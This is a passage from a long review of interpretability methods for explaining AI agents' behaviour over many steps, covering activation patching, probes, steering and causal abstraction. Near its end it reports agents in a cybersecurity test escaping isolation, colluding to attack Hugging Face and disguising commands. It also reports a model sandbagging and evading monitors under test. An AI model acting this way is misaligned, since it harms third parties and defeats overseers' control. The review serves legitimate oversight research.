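In the simplest case, each piece reads one direction of activity and writes one direction. For a table with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, such a piece takes 2,000 numbers to describe, while the full table takes a million. The hope is that any given text needs only a few pieces.

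In 2025 Braun and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition, which estimates how much each piece contributes to an output and trains the pieces so that only a few contribute at a time. Later that year Bushnaq and colleagues proposed stochastic parameter decomposition. It learns to predict which pieces are necessary for each input and weakens the others by random amounts during training, so that the output stays about the same without them. Both groups began with toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew.

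Yan and colleagues compared VPD, a parameter decomposition method from 2026, with their own method, which splits a table into two sparse ones. They replaced one feed-forward table at a time in the smallest GPT-2 and in three models with between 0.5 and 3 billion weights. The original VPD did not reproduce the model's behaviour closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits. A modified version did, but it typically needed more connections than their method to explain a task equally well, and over 100 times as much data. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, and VPD may work better when it is not limited to one table at a time.

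Splitting the weights into simple pieces proves little by itself, because there are endless ways to split any table of numbers exactly. Yan and colleagues included exact splits like these as a control. The control pieces connected to nearly every input and output and gave less compact circuits.

### Does a cluster have a job?

All these methods look for parts with few connections between them, but such parts don't necessarily have separate jobs. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) joined two densely connected sub-networks that had to communicate to solve a task. The two specialised only when there were extremely few links between them. With even a moderate number of links, both sub-networks took part in both parts of the task. In a later version of the paper, they conclude that modular structure does not in general guarantee specialised function,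 which also depends on the environment and other properties of the network.

In Filan and colleagues' digit networks, 70% of the twelve clusters' connection strength crosses cluster borders, which is very far from having extremely few links between clusters. On this evidence, we shouldn't expect the clusters to have separate jobs.

The modules one finds also depend on how one groups the units. Some methods group units that respond to similar things in the input, and others group units that have similar effects on the output. Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, found that methods of the same kind usually agree with each other, but that the two kinds agree little. For example, a set of units may all respond to error messages, while some of them help to choose a file and others help to choose a word. Whether that set counts as a module depends on whether the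 investigator groups units by what they respond to or by what they affect.

Damage can impair two abilities separately even when they don't depend on separate modules. Neuropsychologists have long looked for this pattern, called a double dissociation, in which one patient loses ability X but keeps Y, and another loses Y but keeps X. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut examined a network that reads words aloud by way of their meaning. It has no separate parts for concrete words such as "desk" and abstract ones such as "hope". Yet damage to one set of connections mainly impaired abstract words, and severe damage to another set mainly impaired concrete ones.

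One set of connections carried activity from the letters to the meaning, and the other corrected a meaning that was slightly wrong. Neither set was specific to concrete or abstract words. Concrete words had richer meanings in the model, so they benefited more from the correction and were impaired more when it failed. Plaut also found that lesions of the same size and in the same place varied widely in their effects. A researcher with only one or two patients could easily mistake such variation for evidence of modules.

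The network with two units and three features also produces a double dissociation. Fixing unit 2 at 0 leaves only French detection intact. With unit 1 fixed at 0, the network no longer detects French, but a quotation still gives a quotation reading of 0.76 and a chess reading of 0. The quotation reading falls from 1 to 0.76 because unit 1 also helps store quotations and chess. An investigator who looked only at the dissociation might miss this and conclude that unit 1 is the French module and unit 2 handles the rest.

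### How to test a summary

In an account of long behaviour, describing a module separately is useful if a short summary of its inputs and outputs can replace it. Having few connections to the rest of the network makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since a single connection can carry a number on which everything else depends.

Researchers usually test a circuit by keeping only its units or by switching off only those units. A set of units that passes both tests matters for the task, but it may still output hundreds of different numbers that no short summary can replace. The tests therefore don't establish whether the set can be described separately from the rest of the network.

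A stricter test would replace the module's activity. Suppose someone claims that 500 units in the repairing agent's model pass on to the rest of the network only whether the latest tests passed. She could take two texts with different test logs but the same result, and exchange the activity of the 500 units between them. The model's next command should not change. If she then exchanges the activity between a text with a pass and a text with a failure, the model should act as though the result had been switched. This should hold for texts she did not use to find the units, and other behaviour, such as how the model names variables, should stay the same. If exchanging the activity between two texts with failures changes the next command, the 500 units pass on more than the test result.

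A good result on single tokens would not show that the summary is accurate enough for the whole hour. If using the summary changes one token in 10,000, it will change about 18 of the 180,000 tokens in the agent's hour. Most of these changes may be harmless, but one could send the agent to a different file. The investigator would have to compare whole runs with and without the summary, checking how often the agent finds the fault and by what route. She would need many runs of each kind, because the random choice of tokens makes runs differ even without the summary.

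The summary also has to include whatever changes slowly inside the module. The constant that could replace the simulated fly's 4,608 mushroom-body neurons leaves out learning, which changes their output. With that constant, the fly would keep approaching an odour however often punishment followed it.

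## Do these methods explain what an AI agent does over many steps?

Researchers developed most of the methods described so far on short texts with one right answer, such as a string that needs closing. An agent's choices depend on long, messy texts that change after every action. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) tests several of the methods on an agent using live websites. It is probably the most direct test so far of whether they work on agents.

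The agent runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters and 28 layers. At each step, it receives its task, a simplified description of the web page, a list of the actions available there, and a record of its last three steps at most. It then writes a sentence of reasoning and an action, which it should copy from the list. The action includes a type, such as "click", and a selector, a string that identifies a button, link or box on the page. The agent gets at most ten interactions per task.

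The model often writes a selector that isn't on the list. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's website, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, although it could have clicked on "Shop". Aghzal and colleagues call such actions hallucinations and found that they accounted for 32.6% of the 2,071 actions in 300 runs. The invented selectors often contain words like "Search", "Find" or "Explore", which would make sense on many other websites. An explanation should show why the model invents a search box on one page but not on another.

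### Looking for the responsible parts

A search for a circuit assumes that a few parts of the model are responsible for the behaviour. To find them, the researchers took valid actions and disturbed one part at a time, at the point where the model starts to write the text of the selector. They multiplied the output of each feed-forward layer by ten and added random noise to the output of each attention head.

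Most of these changes had little effect. A few made the model write invalid selectors, but these didn't resemble its natural errors. With layer 15 amplified, one valid selector became a string beginning "VA R-1000000000", while the model's natural errors look more like "Search make, model, or keyword". Making the model write gibberish doesn't explain why it normally invents something plausible.

They then tried dozens of combinations. Earlier work on other hallucinations had suggested strengthening attention heads and weakening feed-forward layers. The best combination tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of the feed-forward layers from 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of the hallucinated actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. Because valid actions are about twice as common, the net gain is small. Hallucinations would fall from 326 to about 313 per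 1,000 actions.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread over many parts. This is plausible, but they could test only a tiny share of the possible combinations, so a small set of responsible parts may still exist.

### Which part of the text matters?

The researchers also used activation patching to look for the part of the prompt that leads to the error. They took cases in which the model's selector began with "Search" and added noise to one part of the prompt. Then they restored the original activity at one place in the network at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Search" returned.

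Noise in the task description left this probability at 0.672, and noise at the start of the selector left it at 0.682. Noise in the action list reduced it to 0.325, so the list matters. Restoring the residual stream at layer 27 brought back 0.360, more than restoring any other place. But layer 27 is the last layer, and after it the model only turns the residual stream into probabilities. Restoring it therefore amounts to restoring the answer, and doesn't show where the model worked the answer out. Restoring the output of a single attention or feed-forward layer brought back at most 0.075.

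Knowing that the list matters is also not enough to work out what to change in it. In a well-known earlier experiment on factual recall, replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" changed the model's answer from Paris to Rome. A list of actions has no such obvious replacement, because the error could depend on any of its entries, its length, or something missing from it.

The important part of the prompt also varies from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same selector and could copy it from the record of its last few steps, and noise in the action list did not affect its choice. In the other half, the list was the only source of the selector, and noise there did change the choice. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual programs for finding circuits average over all examples of a task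 and return one circuit, without checking that the model handles every example in the same way. Here, that circuit would mix copying from the list with copying from the record.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses circuit tracing to study how agents handle stored information. Each circuit explains one token position in one forward pass, with attention frozen. The paper traces circuits only in cases where the model got the answer right, so they can show how a successful step works but not what goes wrong in a failed one.

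### A comparison run that goes elsewhere

Activation patching works best with two texts that differ in one way and lead to different outputs, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The web agent's valid and hallucinated actions come from different pages, tasks and histories, so they don't form such pairs.

Aghzal and colleagues tried to create pairs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list and running the step again. This led to a hallucination in only 38% of cases. In those cases, the two prompts for the first step differ in just one entry, so I think that step could still be useful for comparison.

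After that, the two runs soon have little in common. At the next step, they chose the same action in only 28% of pairs. The researchers also measured how similar the two web pages were:

overlap = number of different words on both pages ÷ number of different words on either page

The average overlap was 0.52, about the same as for two pages that each have 100 distinct words and share 68 of them. Patching relies on the computation staying comparable between the runs. After a single action, the pages and the histories differ too, so swapping activity between the runs no longer isolates one difference.

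The same thing would happen with the agent that repairs a program. If an investigator deletes the failed tests from its text, the agent may open different files and write different code. She can still compare outcomes over many runs, but she can't learn what the deleted tests did by copying the activity from minute 40 of one run into minute 40 of another.

### Predicting the error and steering away from it

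Other methods did much better at predicting and preventing the errors. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a layer's activations:

score = (sum over all activations *i* of *wᵢ* × *hᵢ*) + *b*

Here *hᵢ* is an activation, and training on labelled examples sets the weights *wᵢ* and the constant *b*. Aghzal and colleagues trained probes on 1,433 actions to recognise hallucinated ones, and tested them on 356 actions from other runs.

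They measured success by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated action scores higher than a randomly chosen valid one. Suppose two hallucinated actions score 0.9 and 0.4, and two valid ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The hallucinated action scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. The best probe reached 0.80 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

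The researchers then used the probes' weights to steer the model. They added a multiple of one direction to the residual stream, pointing towards the valid side:

new activity = old activity + *α* × direction

The most successful direction came from layer 17 at the start of the selector. The table shows the results at different strengths, including those from a second test in which the prompt gave the actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a standard data format.

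| Strength *α* | Errors corrected | Valid actions spoiled | Errors corrected, numbered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% | not reported |
| 80 | 0% | 96.9% | not reported |

At the best strength, 1,000 actions would include about 95 hallucinations instead of 326. But an action counts as "corrected" if it appears on the list, even if it does nothing for the task. The percentages are also consistent with a test on only 41 hallucinated actions (35 out of 41 is 85.4%). If the test was that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 93%.

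The early prediction and the successful steering come from different points in the text. The probe reached 0.80 at the end of the prompt, but steering there corrected at most 41.5% of errors and spoiled 10.8% of valid actions. Steering succeeded at the start of the selector, after the model had already written its sentence of reasoning.

When the format of the list changed but the tasks and selectors stayed the same, the probes' predictions got much worse and steering corrected 58.1% of errors instead of 85.4%. A change of format shouldn't affect a direction that represents only hallucination, so this direction seems to depend partly on how the prompt presents the actions. Probes and autoencoders work reliably only on data similar to their training data, and an agent's text can change with every website or revision of its software.

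A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text had a similar problem. It has 131,072 features, 64 of them active per token. Of the ten features in layer 27 that differed most between hallucinated and valid actions, most promoted words unrelated to the errors. An autoencoder trained on agents' runs might do better.

### Has the model already decided?

Aghzal and colleagues interpret the early prediction as evidence that a hallucinated action is already determined before the model starts writing. If so, methods that look for the cause only at the token where the error appears could miss it. But the probe may instead be detecting a situation in which errors are likely, such as a page without a search box. It could then predict an error before the model's action was determined.

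One could distinguish these possibilities by running the same prompt 20 times with randomly sampled tokens. The activity at the end of the prompt, and therefore the probe's score, would be identical each time. If the model hallucinated in all 20 runs, the prompt would have determined the outcome. If it hallucinated in only 12, something during the writing must have caused the difference between runs, and no probe at the end of the prompt could detect it.

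The steering result is better evidence about causes, since the researchers changed the activity and the model's choice changed with it. It still doesn't explain why the model moves towards the wrong side on some pages. Steering might counteract whatever causes the errors, or it might make the model copy from the list more often.

Botvinick and Plaut steered their coffee network in much the same way, but they also knew what its internal patterns represented, so they could predict when interruptions would do the most harm. The web agent's probe has not yet led to a similar prediction about which pages will cause trouble, though it could still be very useful as an alarm.

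### Directions that change during a conversation

A direction may change meaning over a long text, even if the format stays the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, using Gemma 3, mainly the 27-billion-parameter version. They gave the model yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each followed by "Yes" or "No", and trained a probe to tell from the model's activity whether the answer was true.

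The margin for each question is the probe's score for the true answer minus its score for the false one. If the true answer scores 2 and the false one −1, the margin is 3. If the scores later change to −1 and 1, the margin is −2, and the probe now labels the false answer as the true one.

A very short conversation was enough to cause this. After a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave two false answers, the margin on new questions turned negative. The researchers therefore trained a more robust probe on data that included opposite-day examples.

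They tested the new probe on two longer conversations, one in which the model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it talks about chakras, supposed centres of spiritual energy, and eventually describes itself as a god. The margins for general science questions stayed positive throughout, but those for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. This happened even though Gemma had not written either conversation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science fiction stories had a much weaker effect.

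The model's answers changed too. It answered 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly without the conversation and none of them after it, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. After the conversation, the probe therefore predicted the model's answers fairly well but was a poor guide to the facts. That weakness may matter less for predicting behaviour than for catching false statements.

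The results for steering are more troubling. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations, just before the answer, that they could push along to make "Yes" more likely. This worked when there was no earlier conversation and after the conversation about consciousness, but after the chakra conversation it made "No" more likely. A successful test in one long text therefore doesn't guarantee success in another.

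The conversations were few and rather extreme, and the researchers have not established how the changes come about. An agent that reads test results for an hour may never adopt a new role in this way. Still, the changes were somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and slight in a 4-billion-parameter one, so more capable models may not be easier to monitor. If an investigator finds a direction that stands for "the tests failed" in the repairing agent's first minute, she should check whether it still does at minute 20 and minute 50. Sparse autoencoder features need the same check, because people normally assume that a feature means the same thing throughout a text.

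### Following success over ten steps

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *From Actions to Understanding*. They tried to tell from a model's activity whether an agent's run was going well. They trained Llama-2-7B to act in two text-based worlds. ScienceWorld has simple science tasks, such as testing whether something conducts electricity, and ALFWorld has household tasks, such as cleaning a tomato and putting it on a shelf.

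They scored each step by letting the agent continue from that point several times and averaging the final rewards. For example, if ten continuations earned rewards totalling 7, the step would score 0.7. They labelled steps with clearly high scores as successful and those with clearly low scores as failing, and left the rest unlabelled. They then trained probes to predict the labels.

From step 2 to step 10, the probes were right 83% to 100% of the time on familiar kinds of ScienceWorld task, 50% to 100% on unfamiliar kinds, and 60% to 95% in ALFWorld. There may have been few test cases per step, since the ALFWorld figures are all multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 cases. The test also left out the unclear steps, which made it easier.

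Kaur and colleagues trained a separate probe for each step, so their results show that the information is present at every step, but not that the same direction represents success at steps 2 and 10. Steering at step 3 raised the agent's accuracy by 1.1%, compared with 6.8% for a method that trains the model on preferred and rejected runs.

These probes could warn a developer early that a run is likely to fail, though they wouldn't show why. The repeated continuations can locate a harmful step without access to the model's activity. If the repairing agent finds the fault in eight of ten continuations started before it opens the wrong file, but in only three of ten started afterwards, then opening that file probably did the most to lower its chance of success.

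### Tracing an answer through earlier text

Instead of following units or features, one can ask how much each piece of earlier text contributed to the answer. This is called token attribution, and long responses cause two problems for it, as Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*. Existing methods need a number of operations roughly proportional to

length of the passage to explain × length of the whole text

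For a 500-token report at the end of the repairing agent's 180,000 tokens, this product is 90 million. The other problem is that most of the credit goes to the model's intermediate reasoning, because it comes between the original prompt and the answer. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, is meant to solve both problems.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, deal with the second problem by recording how each generated piece of text depends on the prompt and on everything generated before it. The shares for each piece add up to 1. Suppose an answer depends 10% on sentence A of the prompt and 90% on a reasoning step, and that step depends 20% on A and 80% on sentence B. Adding up the paths gives

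A: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

B: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

A method that looked only at direct effects would assign B no influence, although B matters most. Walker and Ewetz's method made existing attributions more faithful to the model's behaviour across the models and datasets they tried, with average gains of up to 40%. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) also counts indirect paths, in models that reason about images as well as text. It reports better results than earlier methods on six sets of visual problems.

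Some evidence also suggests that the flow of information between reasoning steps affects whether a model gets the right answer. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, intervened to repair this flow and improved several models' accuracy on mathematics, science and coding tasks without retraining them. This is a positive result on longer reasoning, but an intervention that raises average accuracy doesn't necessarily explain why a model gave a particular answer.

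Token attribution can be far shorter than a unit-level account because it leaves out the units. It might show that the repairing agent changed course mainly because of three lines of test results. But it can't trace the cause further back through the model, because a test program wrote those lines after checking files that the agent had edited ten minutes earlier. An investigator would need the logs to trace that part. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found that other kinds of attribution score could not reliably locate what went wrong in individual agent runs, and that checking the logs worked better.

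### From ten steps to an hour

The web-agent study covers one small model and one kind of error. If each action takes about 100 tokens, ten actions contain about 1,000, while the repairing agent's hour contains about 180,000. The study also analyses actions one at a time, so even if every analysis had succeeded, it would have explained only single choices. The prompt contains at most three earlier steps, so anything older can affect the model only through the web page or through what those steps carry forward.

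The study's negative results are weaker evidence than its positive ones. When steering corrects most errors, we know it can work in that setting. But a search for the responsible parts may fail either because the parts are spread out or because the search is poor. The researchers used an existing autoencoder and didn't build attribution graphs for the errors, so better tools could still lead to a different conclusion.

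Aghzal and colleagues argue that the same difficulties affect other agents. They cite studies of coding agents in which an early mistake in diagnosing a fault carries over into the attempted repair, as with the agent that edits the wrong file. Those studies describe how agents behave, so they support the claim that causes can lie many steps back, but they don't test whether methods for studying a model's activity would find those causes.

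Test cases with known answers would help, but according to Aghzal and colleagues, no such benchmark exists for agents yet. To make one, researchers could add a misleading line to the repairing agent's error report and run the agent many times with and without it. If the agent opened the wrong file much more often with the line present, they would know one cause of the mistake. They could then give the logs and activations to other investigators, without mentioning the line, and see whether any method helped them find it.

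## Which higher-level descriptions explain long behaviour, and what supports them?

An explanation such as "the agent changed course because three tests failed" leaves out individual units and is short enough to use. But people can make up plausible explanations like this for almost any behaviour, so they need a way to tell which ones are true. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued for describing systems above the level of their parts, and researchers have since developed experiments to test whether a given description fits.

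### Why describe a system above its parts?

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that understanding a system that processes information requires knowing what it computes and why, what procedure it follows, and what physical parts carry out the procedure. A cash register, for example, adds prices, and it may do so in decimal or binary, with gears or transistors. Studying the gears would not explain why a shop needs a machine that adds rather than multiplies.

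The repairing agent's task is to make the program pass its tests. Its procedure may be to read the error report, edit the file it suspects, run the tests, and try another file if they fail. Marr thought the levels constrain each other only loosely, so researchers can study a procedure without knowing every unit. They also can't infer the procedure from the task alone, because many procedures could complete the same task.

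Paul Smolensky was more cautious in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). He held that descriptions in terms of concepts and rules only approximate what a connectionist network does, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics, and that the exact laws apply to the units. Botvinick and Plaut's coffee network, which they said contains no schemas, illustrates this. The rule "add sugar unless it's already in" describes its normal runs, but noise can leave the hidden state partway between the pattern for sugar and the pattern for no sugar, which the rule doesn't describe. On Smolensky's view, we should expect to need the units to explain behaviour where the rule fails.

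In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for whether a pattern is real. It is real if someone can use it to describe the data in less space than a complete list would take, even after adding the exceptions. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions, half of them test runs. Recording whether each action was a test run takes 400 bits. Suppose also that the rule "it runs the tests after every edit" takes 100 bits to write down and gets 95% of the actions right. Recording the exceptions then takes

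400 × (0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95)) ≈ 115 bits

The total is 215 bits, so the pattern passes. A rule that is right only 60% of the time would fail, because it would need 388 bits for its exceptions, for a total of 488. Over 10,000 actions, however, the same rule would save about 290 bits, more than the 100 it takes to state. Some regularities are therefore worth describing only when the behaviour is long.

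Dennett's test doesn't show what causes the pattern. The agent's model might issue the command to run the tests, or the software around it might run them automatically after each edit. The record would look the same in both cases, but changing the model's instructions would stop the tests only if the model issues the command.

### Changing a description and a network together

Causal abstraction tests a high-level description of a network by intervening on both. A variable in the description has support if changing it leads to the same result as changing the matching units in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, sets out the general theory.

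Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. One description says that it computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*, and another says that it computes *T* = *b* + *c* and then adds *a*. Both give the right total for every input, so nobody can choose between them from the outputs alone.

Suppose the network runs on 1, 2 and 3, which gives 6, and then on 4, 6 and 7, which gives 17. *S* is 3 in the first run and 10 in the second. If *S* changes to 10 partway through the first run, the output should be 10 + 3 = 13. *T* is 5 in the first run and 13 in the second. If *T* changes to 13 instead, the output should be 1 + 13 = 14.

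Suppose the network has two hidden units:

unit 1 = *a* + *b* + 3*c*

unit 2 = *a* + *b* − *c*

output = (unit 1 + unit 2) / 2

The units hold 12 and 0 in the first run and 31 and 3 in the second. Copying unit 1 from the second run into the first gives an output of 15.5. Copying unit 2 gives 7.5, and copying both gives 17. None of these matches either prediction. But the two units together do store *S*, since

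*S* = (unit 1 + 3 × unit 2) / 4

*c* = (unit 1 − unit 2) / 4

Changing *S* to 10 while keeping *c* at 3 requires setting the units to 19 and 7. The output is then 13, as the first description predicts. *T* can't pass the test in this layer, because the units record only the sum of *a* and *b*, which isn't enough to recover *b* + *c*.

This is an interchange intervention. The same kind of exchange would test whether 500 units in the agent's model pass on only a test result. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers usually aim for an approximate match when they study large models. They repeat the exchange for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network does what the description predicts. If it does so in 90 of 100 exchanges, the interchange intervention accuracy is 90%.

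### When every description fits

The test's result depends on how researchers match variables to units. Suppose a different network has three hidden units that copy *a*, *b* and *c*, and an output unit that adds them in one step. One researcher could call the sum of the first two units *S* and raise it from 3 to 10 by changing the first unit from 1 to 8. The output is then 8 + 2 + 3 = 13, as predicted. Another could call the sum of the last two units *T* and raise it from 5 to 13 by changing the second unit from 2 to 10. The output is then 1 + 10 + 3 = 14, also as predicted. Both descriptions pass, although the network never adds two of the numbers before the third.

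More flexible mappings make the problem much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the mapping, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. Roughly, different inputs have to produce different activity in each layer, and each layer has to be able to produce every output. The mapping can then identify the input from the activity, calculate the algorithm's answer itself, and set the activity so that the network gives that answer.

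Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Untrained language models with random weights can't do this task, but they reached 100% accuracy on the interchange test when the mapping was flexible.

The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which multiply activations by fixed numbers and add them up, as in the formula for *S*. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) partly defends this restriction because nobody has yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, but researchers who search only with linear mappings are unlikely to find one. Small recurrent networks sometimes store sequences non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that not everything in a network is linear.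 The restriction also doesn't help with the network that copies its inputs, where both mappings are linear.

An untrained network makes a useful control. If the same search does as well on random weights, its success is not evidence of what the trained network learned. Sutter and colleagues found that the mapping needed for a perfect score gets simpler as training progresses, so a simple mapping is some evidence for the description. They see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow.

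Some descriptions avoid the problem because they concern the text rather than the network's activity. An investigator can check whether the failed tests made the agent change course by editing the lines that report them, without deciding which units represent failure.

### Which sentences change the answer?

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this idea to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They measured how much each sentence affects the final answer, because they consider single tokens too fine a unit for such long texts and paragraphs likely to mix several steps.

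The study used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and ten mathematics problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, the study included one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. They then compared the two sets of final answers:

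importance = sum over all answers of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is the share of continuations that reach a given answer without the sentence, and *q* is the share with it. Suppose there are only two answers, and 40% of continuations are right without the sentence and 80% with it. The importance is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) = 0.38. The importance is 0 if the sentence makes no difference to the shares.

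When a model continues from just before a sentence, it often writes nearly the same sentence again, which would make the original look unimportant. The researchers therefore counted only continuations in which the new sentence differed enough in meaning from the original.

Sentences that state a plan or express doubt, including those that go back on an earlier step, had more influence on the answer than calculations, which made up about a third of all sentences. Calculations matter most under an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. But this method can miss the effect of a plan, which may not help until the model has carried it out.

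One problem asks how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated 20, from five digits of four bits each. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The chance of a right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began converting the number to decimal. It got 419,430, calculated that this takes 19 bits, and pointed out the conflict with 20. The older method did not identify the role of sentence 13.

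Bogdan and colleagues also measured influence inside the model by blocking all attention to one sentence and recording how the predictions for later sentences changed. The results agreed weakly with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 pieces of reasoning, with an average rank correlation of 0.20 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation was 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Blocking attention measures only direct effects, while resampling includes indirect ones, so the two shouldn't agree perfectly. Blocking can also push the model into an unnatural state, which makes resampling the better evidence here.

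Resampling can miss a sentence's importance if the model would have reached the same answer another way. Switching off single units has the same weakness. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't fully dealt with such cases. They also studied problems with a single right answer, and their model received no new information while it worked.

The agent time required grows quickly with the length of the run. At 29 tokens per sentence, the repairing agent's 180,000 tokens would contain about 6,200 sentences. Running 100 continuations from each sentence, at an average of half an hour each, would take 310,000 hours. Starting with 12 points five minutes apart would take about 650 hours, and the investigator could then look more closely between the two points where the chance of success changes most. The investigator would need a copy of the agent's files at each point, since restoring the text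 alone would leave later edits in place.

### What explained several days of behaviour?

In July 2026, agents OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 had found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. Neither source contains activations or weights.

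The resulting explanation refers to goals, beliefs and assignments. For example, the agents soon worked out how to generate the secret codes they were supposed to capture, but many kept working for days. They believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up such a check. How the scoring program actually worked therefore can't explain why the agents kept going. The explanation has to include what they believed about it, which their written reasoning shows.

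One could also test this explanation by having new agents in the same situation read that the scoring program ignores how they got the code. If the explanation is right, more of them should submit the code and stop.

The investigation shows how hard such evidence is to use even without looking at units. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some communication was missing from their data, and about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained commands that an agent had successfully disguised, though all the disguises they saw were small in scale. METR could still check some claims by sampling. To estimate the reach of one coordinating agent, the investigators took 30 transcripts at random and found that in nine of them the agent had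 received assignments that originated with the coordinator.

### When written reasoning misleads

A sentence in a model's reasoning can affect what the model does next even if it misstates why the model wrote it. Resampling measures only the effect. Suppose the repairing agent writes "the error report points to the parser" and then opens the parser file. Resampling may show that the sentence made it open the file, but the model may have settled on the parser because of a file name it saw earlier. An investigator could check by removing the error report and the file name separately and seeing which removal changes the sentence.

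Models can also describe their own processing wrongly. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one instead of the two paths they had found inside it.

A model may also leave things out of its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage.

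These results come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking reasoning, and it says Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The transcript of an ordinary hour of programming may therefore be fairly informative. But a method that relies on written reasoning is least reliable when the model is concealing something, which is one of the main cases where people would want an explanation. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

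### Words the model hasn't written

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to read some of what a model represents but does not output. They looked for activity that makes a model more likely to produce a given word, either immediately or later in the text.

Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. At each layer *l*, they make a small change in the residual stream *h*(*l*) and calculate its effect on the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 texts gives a table of numbers, *J*(*l*). The scores for all the words (strictly, tokens) in the model's vocabulary are then

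scores = softmax(*W* × norm(*J*(*l*) × *h*(*l*)))

*W* is the table the model normally uses to turn its final activity into word scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the result into positive shares that add up to 1. Averaging over many texts picks out words the model is generally ready to produce, not just the next word.

About 25 of these word directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in activity. The researchers call this part of the activity the J-space. They compare it to the brain's proposed "global workspace", which would make a small amount of information available to many processes at once.

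To test whether the J-space affects answers, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 texts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-lens although the word is not in the text. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the answer changed to 6. Over 50 such texts, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time. This is an interchange test with a linear mapping, which the researchers fixed in advance instead of fitting to these texts.

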